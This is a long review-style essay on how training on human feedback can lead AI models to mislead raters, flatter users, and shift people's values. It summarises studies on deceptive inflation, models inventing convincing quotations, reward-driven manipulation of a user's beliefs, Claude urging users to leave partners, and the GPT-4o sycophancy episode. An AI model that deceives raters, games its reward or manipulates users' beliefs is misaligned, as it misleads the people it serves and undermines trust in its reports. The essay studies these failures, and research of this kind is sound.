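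More feedback of this kind would not help. Suppose the user values a genuine booking at 5, an honest report that the restaurant is full at 0, and a stolen booking at −10. She sees only that she has a booking, and thinks there is a 99% chance that it is genuine, so its expected value to her is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × (−10) = 4.85. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she would prefer the stolen booking to the honest report more than 99% of the time, and so would a million other users in her position.

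Lang and colleagues, including Dragan, proved that ordinary RLHF in such cases favours whatever looks best to the rater. Whenever that differs from what is best, the resulting policy has at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the AI makes its results look better than they are, for instance by hiding error messages while it installs software. In overjustification, it makes the actual result worse in order to make a good impression, for instance by filling the screen with needlessly detailed logs to prove that it worked hard.

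Lang and colleagues also asked whether developers could correct for what raters cannot see. Suppose the developers know that the user is 99% sure her booking is genuine. From her feedback, they can infer that 0.99 times the value of a genuine booking plus 0.01 times the value of a stolen one is 4.85. The values could be 5 for a genuine booking and −10 for a stolen one, but they could also be 4.8 and 9.8, which would mean that she prefers stolen bookings. Her ratings of bookings she knows to be genuine would in principle show which pair is right. In practice, an error of 0.05 in those ratings would change the estimate for stolen bookings by about 5 points. Modelling the rater's limited view did improve results in Lang and colleagues' small experiments. Their theory shows that it sometimes removes the ambiguity completely and sometimes cannot.

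Dragan recommends that models stay uncertain about what people want, as a machine in an assistance game does. She expects this to help with accidental patterns, such as a model concluding from a few well-rated answers that people want emojis everywhere, but says it will not correct systematically biased feedback. Developers can write a rule against stealing reservations only if they have thought of the problem.

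### An experiment on approval and correctness

For a time, the best-known evidence that this happens with language models was Wen, Zhong and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and asked people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF.

For the questions, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes per question, and 10 students who knew Python judged the programs, with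 ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After training, the first model invented more convincing quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The second wrote tangled programs that passed every test the students tried but failed others. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

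In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original study's code and reported serious flaws. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but during training the model received fewer than 500, which was too little to work out the answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound right but can hardly learn to answer correctly. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code.

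Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward, using a newer model, letting it reason before answering, and showing the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though they no longer saw the reward rise as accuracy fell. Missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but perhaps not everything that Wen and colleagues saw. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not ask people to judge the new outputs. They report that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as a realistic part of the design.

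The 2024 result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF and better evidence about what happens when neither the model nor its judge can check the facts. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. They doubt that the experiment shows how strong the incentive is when developers train on paid raters' judgements.

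### Raters under strain

Raters' working conditions might add another systematic error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who spend long periods rating distressing material may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional reassurance. After such work, raters might favour the warm reply to the man at the bar more than they otherwise would.

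Suppose 20% of ratings come from people in such a state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. An even split would become 53% to 47%, and the comforting reply's score in a fitted Bradley–Terry model would be about 0.12 higher than the other reply's. This lead is small, but it would recur across many similar prompts, and training can enlarge it.

Raters often share an employer, a schedule and a stream of material, so their states may also be correlated. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Together they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't increase the average lean of 3 points, but it makes it harder to measure. Checks of agreement between raters could also fail to detect the lean.

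Nobody has yet shown that psychological strain changes raters' preferences in RLHF. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their idea as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. If it is right, preferences should drift during long sessions and after runs of disturbing prompts. If preferences stay stable once researchers account for the topic, the model version and the rating instructions, the hypothesis loses support. Some of the tests need records that only AI companies and their contractors hold.

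### What would settle the question

Researchers could test the optimists' reply by deliberately hiding something from raters. They would train a capable model on ratings from users who see only whether they have a booking, then check whether it steals reservations when a restaurant is full. If the model kept refusing to steal even though theft earned better ratings, its knowledge of people would have filled in what the feedback left out. If it stole more as training went on, the critics would be right that such knowledge does not protect the target. Repeating Wen and colleagues' study with full passages, a current model and human judges would show how often this happens without a deliberate setup.

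A test of pooled ratings would be easier to run. Researchers could ask the same people which answer they prefer and how much each answer would help or harm them, then check how often the fitted reward favours answers that do more harm than good on average. The theory shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

One could test whether a model can recover a single person's values by giving it what they approved of on Friday and having it predict what they will approve of on Sunday, when they know how things turned out. Accurate predictions for people whose Sunday answers it had not seen would suggest that the assumptions it learned from human writing are good enough for practical use, even if the theorem holds for behaviour alone. But this test treats Sunday's answer as correct, which the ratings cannot show.

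## Which values count when people's values change

The man at the bar could honestly give the same reply different ratings on Friday and Sunday. Before asking which rating an AI should follow, it helps to know how much people's judgements change over a few days without anyone trying to change them.

### The same patients, a few days apart

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight details described each patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life a transplant would add, how much they used to drink and whether they had committed violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions. Those who finished all five took a little over eight days on average.

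Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details in a new order each time so that people would not remember them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

Response instability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that differ from their usual answer. Someone who sees a pair ten times and chooses the same patient eight times has an instability of 20%. Someone who tossed a coin each time would average about 38%. Participants averaged between 6% and 20%, depending on the pair. Their answers were most stable when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient, and less stable when the details were more evenly balanced.

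People also changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that the two patients were nearly tied, and when they took more details into account. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are more than random noise. This pattern is weak evidence for that conclusion, because random noise would also change close decisions more often, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model.

A person could answer those six pairs consistently and still change how they weigh patients in general, so the researchers also measured model instability. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the predictions of models from two sessions on 10,000 random pairs, adjusting for chance agreement. If two models' predictions match on 80% of pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, the stability score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, where 1 means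 complete agreement. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Noise affects this measure too. Two models fitted to erratic answers will differ even if the person's values stay the same, and people with unstable answers did tend to have unstable models. But constant noise would make models from neighbouring sessions disagree as much as models from distant ones. The decline in agreement over time is therefore better evidence that something about the participants was changing, though it may have been their patience rather than their values.

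Instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on each measure, which left 147 people stable on both and 153 unstable on both. Models trained separately on each person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. For a version of GPT-2 trained on pooled answers, the gap was 5 points. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since no model can predict random variation in a person's answers. However, errors for the unstable group also increased with the number of questions since training in three of four tests, which suggests that the models were going out of date.

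### What the choices leave out

Suppose two people each see the same pair of patients ten times over five sessions and choose patient A eight times. Ann chooses B twice, in different sessions. Ben chooses A throughout the first four sessions and B both times in the fifth. Both have a response instability of 20%, but only Ben seems to have changed his mind. We can't tell from his answers why he switched. He may have thought harder about what a transplant is for, or he may have been distracted by a headache.

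In the study, the people with the steadiest answers relied on fewer details as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and wanted a quicker way through the 60 cases, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. If they were tired, an AI should probably follow their earlier answers, but if they had worked out what mattered, it should follow the later ones.

Existing training methods rely on one explanation or another for why people's answers change. Some give recent answers more weight, which makes sense if people have changed their minds. Others limit the effect of erratic answers, which makes sense if the changes are noise. Suppose someone favours the patient with more children in 80% of relevant pairs in the first session, and the figure falls steadily to 50% by the fifth. Developers could train an AI to match the 80%, the 50% or the average of 65%, but they could not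 tell from the answers alone which was right. Armstrong and Mindermann described this problem of separating values from errors, which is harder here because both can change.

Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. That would probably help, but people do not always describe their own reasoning accurately. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each detail had influenced them. The people with the steadiest answers gave ratings that differed most from the weights implied by their choices, and they reported using more details than they seemed to use. The difference between groups was only borderline significant.

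The participants were also members of the public judging imaginary patients over a few days. Keswani and colleagues think preferences might change more over longer periods, and note that medical professionals may decide differently.

### A model in which the person can change

Nobody in the kidney study was trying to change the participants' minds. An AI that talks with someone every day can change that person's mind even if its developers never intended it to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this situation mathematically.

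Reinforcement learning usually relies on a Markov decision process. This has a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, written θ, and call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It has two main parts:

- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s with the person in state of mind θ, leads to state s′ and state of mind θ′.
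- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step as judged by someone in state of mind θ.

A person in any state of mind can judge any step, including those that happen when they are in a different state. A sober man, for example, can have views about what an assistant should tell him when he is drunk.

The model uses θ for anything that affects a person's judgement, including beliefs and moods. Someone who has eaten breakfast no longer wants it, but it would be odd to say their values had changed. Carroll and colleagues would prefer to treat such cases separately, but current methods for learning rewards pick up whatever affects a rating. In practice, it is therefore hard to separate changes in values from everything else in their model, as it was in the kidney study.

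If some policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the AI can follow it. Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous when no such policy exists. In that case, even complete knowledge of what the person wants in each state of mind does not determine what the AI should do.

Their main example is a man called Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy material, which makes him a believer or keeps him one. It can also do nothing, which returns him to his natural outlook or leaves him there. Bob scores the two actions as follows:

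| Bob's outlook | Show conspiracy material | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | +10 |
| Believer | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, which scores each step by Bob's outlook at that step. If the system shows him the material every time, the first step scores −100 and each later step scores 100, so the total over H steps is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200. Leaving him alone scores 10H in total.

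| Number of steps | Leave Bob alone | Always show the material |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

When the horizon is longer than two steps, the optimal policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because his later approval outweighs his initial objection. This is true even if the system places no value on conspiracy theories and has an accurate model of what Bob wants.

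Whether this result is good depends on which of Bob's two outlooks is used to judge it. Judged entirely by his natural outlook, ten steps of conspiracy material are worth −1,000 and ten steps of nothing are worth 100. Judged by his outlook as a believer, the material is worth 1,000 and doing nothing is worth −1,000.

Carroll and colleagues note that the natural Bob could exaggerate his objection to outweigh his future approval, but the believer could then exaggerate his approval in return, and neither would have a reason to stop. They are answering a possible defence of real-time reward, which is that if the numbers are right, Bob really is better off as a believer, and if he isn't, his first objection should have been much stronger than −100. Adding up the scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, which is contested.

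The same numbers can also describe a case where influence seems kind. When Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, she does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even at times when she will be too tired to welcome them. Many people would be more comfortable with the AI influencing Diana than Bob, but the two cases are mathematically identical. Any rule that uses only the numbers must treat them the same way, so if the right answers differ, it will get one of them wrong.

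### When changing someone pays off

The Bob example uses convenient numbers, but Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result (Theorem 1). It covers simplified cases with two possible reward functions, no randomness, and an action that changes the person permanently. If the AI can earn a higher average real-time reward per step after changing the person than it ever could without changing them, then every optimal policy changes them when the horizon is long enough.

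This is because the AI loses points once for changing someone but gains points at every later step. If it loses 1,000 points for the change and then gains one extra point per step, it comes out ahead after about 1,000 steps. The result does not strictly cover Bob's case, because he can return to his natural outlook, but the same reasoning applies.

The theorem describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. It covers good influence as well as bad, so a reading tutor whose pupils come to love books could meet its condition. It does not imply that a short horizon is safe, since some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, bring immediate reward.

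### Fixing a person's original values

One response is to record Bob's values at the start and ignore any later change. The AI would then gain nothing by making him easier to please. If Bob starts with his natural outlook, this works, and the AI leaves him alone.

But Bob may already be a believer when developers collect his feedback. The system will then keep showing him conspiracy material. If he happens to return to his natural outlook and objects, the system still scores its next step at the believer's +100 rather than the −100 Bob would now give, so it turns him back into a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

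They also describe a man called Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on his current preferences. If Charlie approves of unhealthy ways of thinking when the developers record his preferences, the chatbot may keep encouraging that thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question it.

Serving someone's original values can also push them away from those values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants more than anything to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. He isn't trying to become one, but his AI assistant could persuade him to. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and no longer wants it, so he scores each further step at −10. An AI that maximises his original reward will persuade him to become a poet and keep him in that life, because it ignores his later view.

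Developers could retrain the system regularly on fresh feedback, which should help if something other than the AI has changed the person's mind. Charlie might talk to a friend, see his habits differently and start rating the chatbot's replies lower. But if the system has kept Bob believing in conspiracy theories, he will ask for more material about them, and the new feedback will support the old policy. With many users and successive models, this could become a feedback loop, but the problem can arise with one user and one model.

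This weakens the optimists' case for relying on fresh feedback. To tell whether the AI had changed people's values, developers would need evidence of how those values would have changed without it.

### Eight possible targets

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could pursue when people's values may change. Each determines whose judgement counts, and each has a serious flaw.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
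|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can reward the AI for making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything that happened | Ignores earlier objections, so changing Bob pays off even over one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old values, or push people away from them, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Cannot aim for better values than those, and can still push Derek into poetry |
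| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided that the AI leaves the course of their values unchanged | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | Still rewards influence that works immediately, and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the AI can still push the person away from it |
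| Unambiguous improvement (ParetoUD) | Every state of mind the person could reach, none of which may prefer that the AI had done nothing | May allow only doing nothing |

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time resemble real-time reward. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition resembles privileged reward, because it relies on what people would want under ideal conditions.

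Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF for language models to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. They also list it under myopic reward, which fits how models are usually trained, on one answer at a time. They acknowledge that these comparisons are approximate. Most paid raters won't use the assistant for months, so training on their ratings rewards persuading a rater during one reading more directly than it rewards changing a user over a year. Training on users' own ratings over long conversations would be closer to the Bob example.

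The last objective in the table, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most cautious. It permits an AI to influence a person only if every version of that person would be at least as satisfied as if the AI had done nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, it selects one for which no alternative would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

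Doing nothing for ten steps scores 100 by Bob's natural outlook. Showing him conspiracy material just once would reduce the score to −10, so the rule forbids it. For the same reason, the rule forbids the trainer from ever nudging Diana to exercise. The rule protects Bob, but it also prevents an AI from nudging people in ways they might later be very grateful for.

Several of the objectives also depend on knowing what would happen if the AI did nothing, which is hard to define for an assistant that someone already uses every day. If the man at the bar asks about one beer and gets no reply, the silence itself may affect what he does.

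The model also cannot directly represent how a person's values changed. People may welcome a new opinion they reached through a good argument but resent the same opinion if they learn that flattery produced it. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score changes in their own state of mind as well as the AI's actions. This might help separate Diana's case from Bob's, since Diana could say in advance that she wants to become more energetic. It would not settle every case, because Bob the believer would probably also approve of the way he came to believe.

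### Helping people without a complete theory

Carroll and colleagues think there is still hope despite these flaws. People have no agreed theory of which of a friend's wishes count when the friend changes, but they usually manage to help one another in ways they consider acceptable. Groups also make decisions despite mathematical proofs that no voting rule has every desirable property. Developers might therefore aim for an AI that makes acceptable compromises rather than seek a single correct objective.

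This is a reasonable hope for an assistant that behaves like a considerate friend. A friend might encourage Diana to go for a run, notice that she is annoyed and drop the subject. Friends also have limited influence, and other people in Diana's life can disagree with them. The comparison is weaker if training rewards an AI for getting good reactions from millions of users, because it may then learn ways of influencing people that a friend would never try.

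The reply also leaves developers with the choice they hoped to avoid, because an AI that aims for acceptable compromises still needs a way to decide which compromises are acceptable. If it learns this from feedback, the values of the people giving it may have changed too.

### Handing moral judgement to an AI

The mathematical model shows when changing people would earn an AI more reward, but not whether today's assistants do change people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

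The researchers couldn't observe what users valued, so they mainly measured the potential for harm. A moderate rating for value judgements meant the user regularly relied on Claude to decide what was right or wrong. A severe rating meant the user systematically handed moral judgement over to Claude, for example by saying they trusted only its ethical guidance.

Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

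In one group of severe cases, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong or whether their partner loved them. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them, without helping users work out what they wanted from the relationship. Users rarely disagreed. Anthropic emphasises that users had usually asked for these judgements and that Claude complied.

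People can ask for a moral judgement without changing their values. Someone might ask Claude whether they had been unfair to a friend, accept the answer and still care about fairness as much as before. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found signs of users adopting false beliefs in 0.048% of the conversations and of users acting against their values in 0.018%, but no cases of distorted value judgements.

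That last result is weak evidence that such distortion does not happen. The researchers could detect distortion only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. A user who had not noticed their values changing would have no reason to complain.

### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions.

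The pattern changed in conversations with signs of actual distortion. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have made value judgements or taken actions that were not their own, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

The low ratings are unsurprising, because the signs of distorted values and actions often included expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it well. The high ratings for false beliefs are more worrying, because they suggest that developers can use a thumbs down to detect harm that users have noticed, but may reward unnoticed harm if they optimise for a thumbs up.

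The comparison is limited because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same question. People might also rate personal conversations higher in general, but Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across different subjects, which makes that explanation less likely. Moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year. They could not tell whether this happened because Claude changed, its users changed, or different users chose to leave ratings.

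A reward model used in training may behave differently from raw user ratings, so the researchers also tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They created 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, such as requests to be told what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers examined which answers the reward model chose as best from larger and larger sets.

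The share of answers that took over the user's judgement changed little. This reward model therefore did not strongly encourage the behaviour, as raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have, but it did not discourage it either. The prompts were artificial, and the AI grader sometimes classified similar answers differently.

Sharma and colleagues cite two studies that measure effects on people more directly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people became less willing to repair a personal conflict after interacting with a sycophantic AI. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions in the finished text. These results show that AI can influence what people intend and write. They are weaker evidence that it can change their values, which Sharma and colleagues define as deeper principles that guide a person across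 many situations.

A stronger test would measure people's values before and after several months of using an AI, and compare the changes with those in similar people who had not used it. Keswani and colleagues' results show why the comparison group matters. If 15% of people's moral judgements would have changed anyway, researchers who followed only AI users could mistake ordinary inconsistency for the AI's influence. If 25% of the AI users' judgements changed, the extra 10 percentage points would be evidence that the AI had an effect.

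Researchers would still have to decide whether the effect was good. They could ask users whether they endorsed the change, but users like Bob would say yes. They could show the users' original answers to people who had not used the AI, but those people might object to a change that came from learning something new. Asking users beforehand which kinds of influence they would accept might be the fairest option, though it would put their earlier values above their later ones.

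## How optimisation enlarges small errors in feedback

Many of the errors described so far are small. Strain among raters, for example, might turn an even split in their preferences into 53% against 47%. Few users would notice if a trained model reproduced that difference at its original size. But training favours whichever answers score highest, so a slight preference among raters can decide what the model does most of the time.

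### When training makes a behaviour more common

Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens. As explained earlier, ideal RLHF multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a weight, e^(β·r), where r is the answer's reward and β is the optimisation pressure. Let g be 1 if an answer endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Training then changes how often the model endorses false beliefs by

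Cov(g, e^(β·r)) / Z

Z, the average weight, is always positive, so training makes endorsement more common exactly when the covariance is positive. This happens when endorsing answers tend to have larger weights than the starting model's other answers, whatever the reason. For example, if endorsing answers are also warmer, training will increase endorsement even if raters care only about warmth.

The formula becomes simpler when every answer either endorses the belief or corrects it. Suppose the starting model endorses it with probability p. Let m₁ be the average weight of endorsing answers and m₀ the average weight of correcting ones. After reweighting, endorsing answers make up p·m₁ of a total Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. Subtracting the original share p from the new share p·m₁/Z gives

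change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

In one of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues used, someone asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that they think it does. Suppose raters prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects the mistake in 55 of 100 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the agreeing answer a reward that is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20 points. Suppose also that the starting model agrees 30% of the time, that all agreeing answers get the same reward, and that all correcting answers do too. If the reward for correcting answers is 0 and β is 10, m₀ is 1 and m₁ is e^(10 × 0.2007), or about 7.44. Z is 2.93, so the rate of agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 6.44 / 2.93 = 0.46, from 30% to 76%.

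This result also holds if rewards vary within each group, as long as both groups have the same spread and one is shifted up by 0.20 points.

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 76% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 36% |

The last column shows why training changes a model little when it is confident in its own answer. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.21 when the model initially gives endorsing answers 30% of the time, but only about 0.01 when it starts at 1%, because training then has few endorsing answers to favour. This protection weakens as optimisation pressure rises. It also depends on the model staying confident after the user gives an opinion, and a model that answers a neutral question correctly may become less confident when someone disagrees with it.

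Testing under light pressure can be misleading if the rewards for endorsing and correcting answers have different spreads. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 99% of endorsing answers score 0 and the other 1% are so charming that they score 3. If endorsement starts at 30%, it falls to 16% at β = 1 but rises to 64% at β = 3. The rare charming answers hardly affect the average reward, but their weight grows much faster than that of the others as β rises. In a similar example from Shapira and colleagues, heavier pressure reduces endorsement, so the error can also shrink.

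### Where the lean comes from

Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley–Terry model describes raters accurately, the average reward gap between endorsing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing answer. They also show that when the Bradley–Terry model is only roughly accurate, a large enough bias among raters still produces a gap in the same direction. In their idealised account, the reward model learns exactly what raters prefer, and the harm comes from optimising for it.

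Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement. An agreeable answer can seem kinder, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. Raters may also share the user's false belief. The second reason should matter most when people rate answers to their own questions, so the researchers conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophancy than ratings by independent workers. They did not test this, but it matters for chat products, where the person who clicks the thumbs up usually wrote the prompt.

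Their experiments measured how often existing reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The largest model was about as prone to this as the smallest.

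The researchers then generated several answers with a different model and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

On most prompts, then, the reward favoured correction, and optimisation made the model more truthful. The 30–40% figure is also uncertain, because the model wrote the two kinds of answer under different instructions. Answers written to support the user may have sounded more confident or encouraging, and the reward models may have scored them higher for their tone. Even if tone explained the gap, training would still increase agreement.

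### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing endorsement is

λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the muscle example, λ is 0.20, exactly the size of the gap, and agreement stays at 30%. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so it gives up as little as possible of whatever else training taught.

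The penalty doesn't make the model less sycophantic than it was before RLHF. It also needs a detector that recognises agreement, including agreement by tone or selective emphasis, and the model may learn to give answers that the detector misses. The developers must also know which beliefs are false, because a penalty on all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. They can do this for questions about muscle and fat, but nobody can look up whether the man at the bar is right that one beer won't hurt. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, though they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), where a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

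### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was clear by Sunday that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

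The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

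Small changes can combine in this way because training shifts the model towards whichever answer has the higher total reward. The numbers in this example are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its own. Suppose the original reward scored correction 0.20 points higher than agreement, and two separate changes each shifted the difference by 0.15 points in favour of agreement. With β at 10 and a starting model that agrees 30% of the time, the original reward would reduce agreement to 5%. With either change alone, correction would still score slightly higher and agreement would fall to 21%. With both, agreement would score 0.10 points higher than correction and rise to 54%.

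Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

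The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it measured much the same thing. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably do well in a test that counts them. The testers noticed a problem because they judged the model against a different standard, OpenAI's written description of how it should behave.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over bad behaviour even when user tests looked good. Measuring long-term satisfaction has the same weakness as ratings given in hindsight, because the model's advice may have changed what people want by then.

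The episode is the best-known case of feedback training going wrong in a product, but it is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also doesn't show that user feedback always has this effect, since OpenAI says such feedback is often useful and that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

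### How much people prefer agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides better evidence that users reward flattery. The researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on requests for personal advice and descriptions of harmful acts. On average, the models affirmed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

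One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

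The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either affirmed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those who talked to the affirming AI rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In all three experiments, participants rated the quality of affirming answers higher, by 9–15%.

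A reward model trained on these participants' ratings would therefore have learned to score answers higher when they made people less willing to apologise. Participants often called the affirming AI "objective" or "fair", so they would have had little reason to correct for its bias. In another experiment, a neutral, machine-like tone did not significantly reduce the effect on people's judgements, which suggests that removing the gushing language would not be enough.

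Cheng and colleagues compared affirming answers with disapproving ones and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of being criticised, and a tactful answer that raised the other person's side might have been rated higher. All the participants were in the United States, and the researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. The survey of 11 models also does not show that feedback training made them sycophantic, because it did not compare them with versions from before that training. Its results fit the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, but the models could also have learned to affirm people from the text they were first trained on.

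### When the reward model is wrong

Shapira and colleagues assume that the reward model has learned raters' preferences perfectly. Real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, which adds another error for optimisation to enlarge. To measure this error separately, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a large reward model whose score, the gold reward, they treated as always right. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its judgements, optimised a language model against each proxy, and checked the results against the gold reward.

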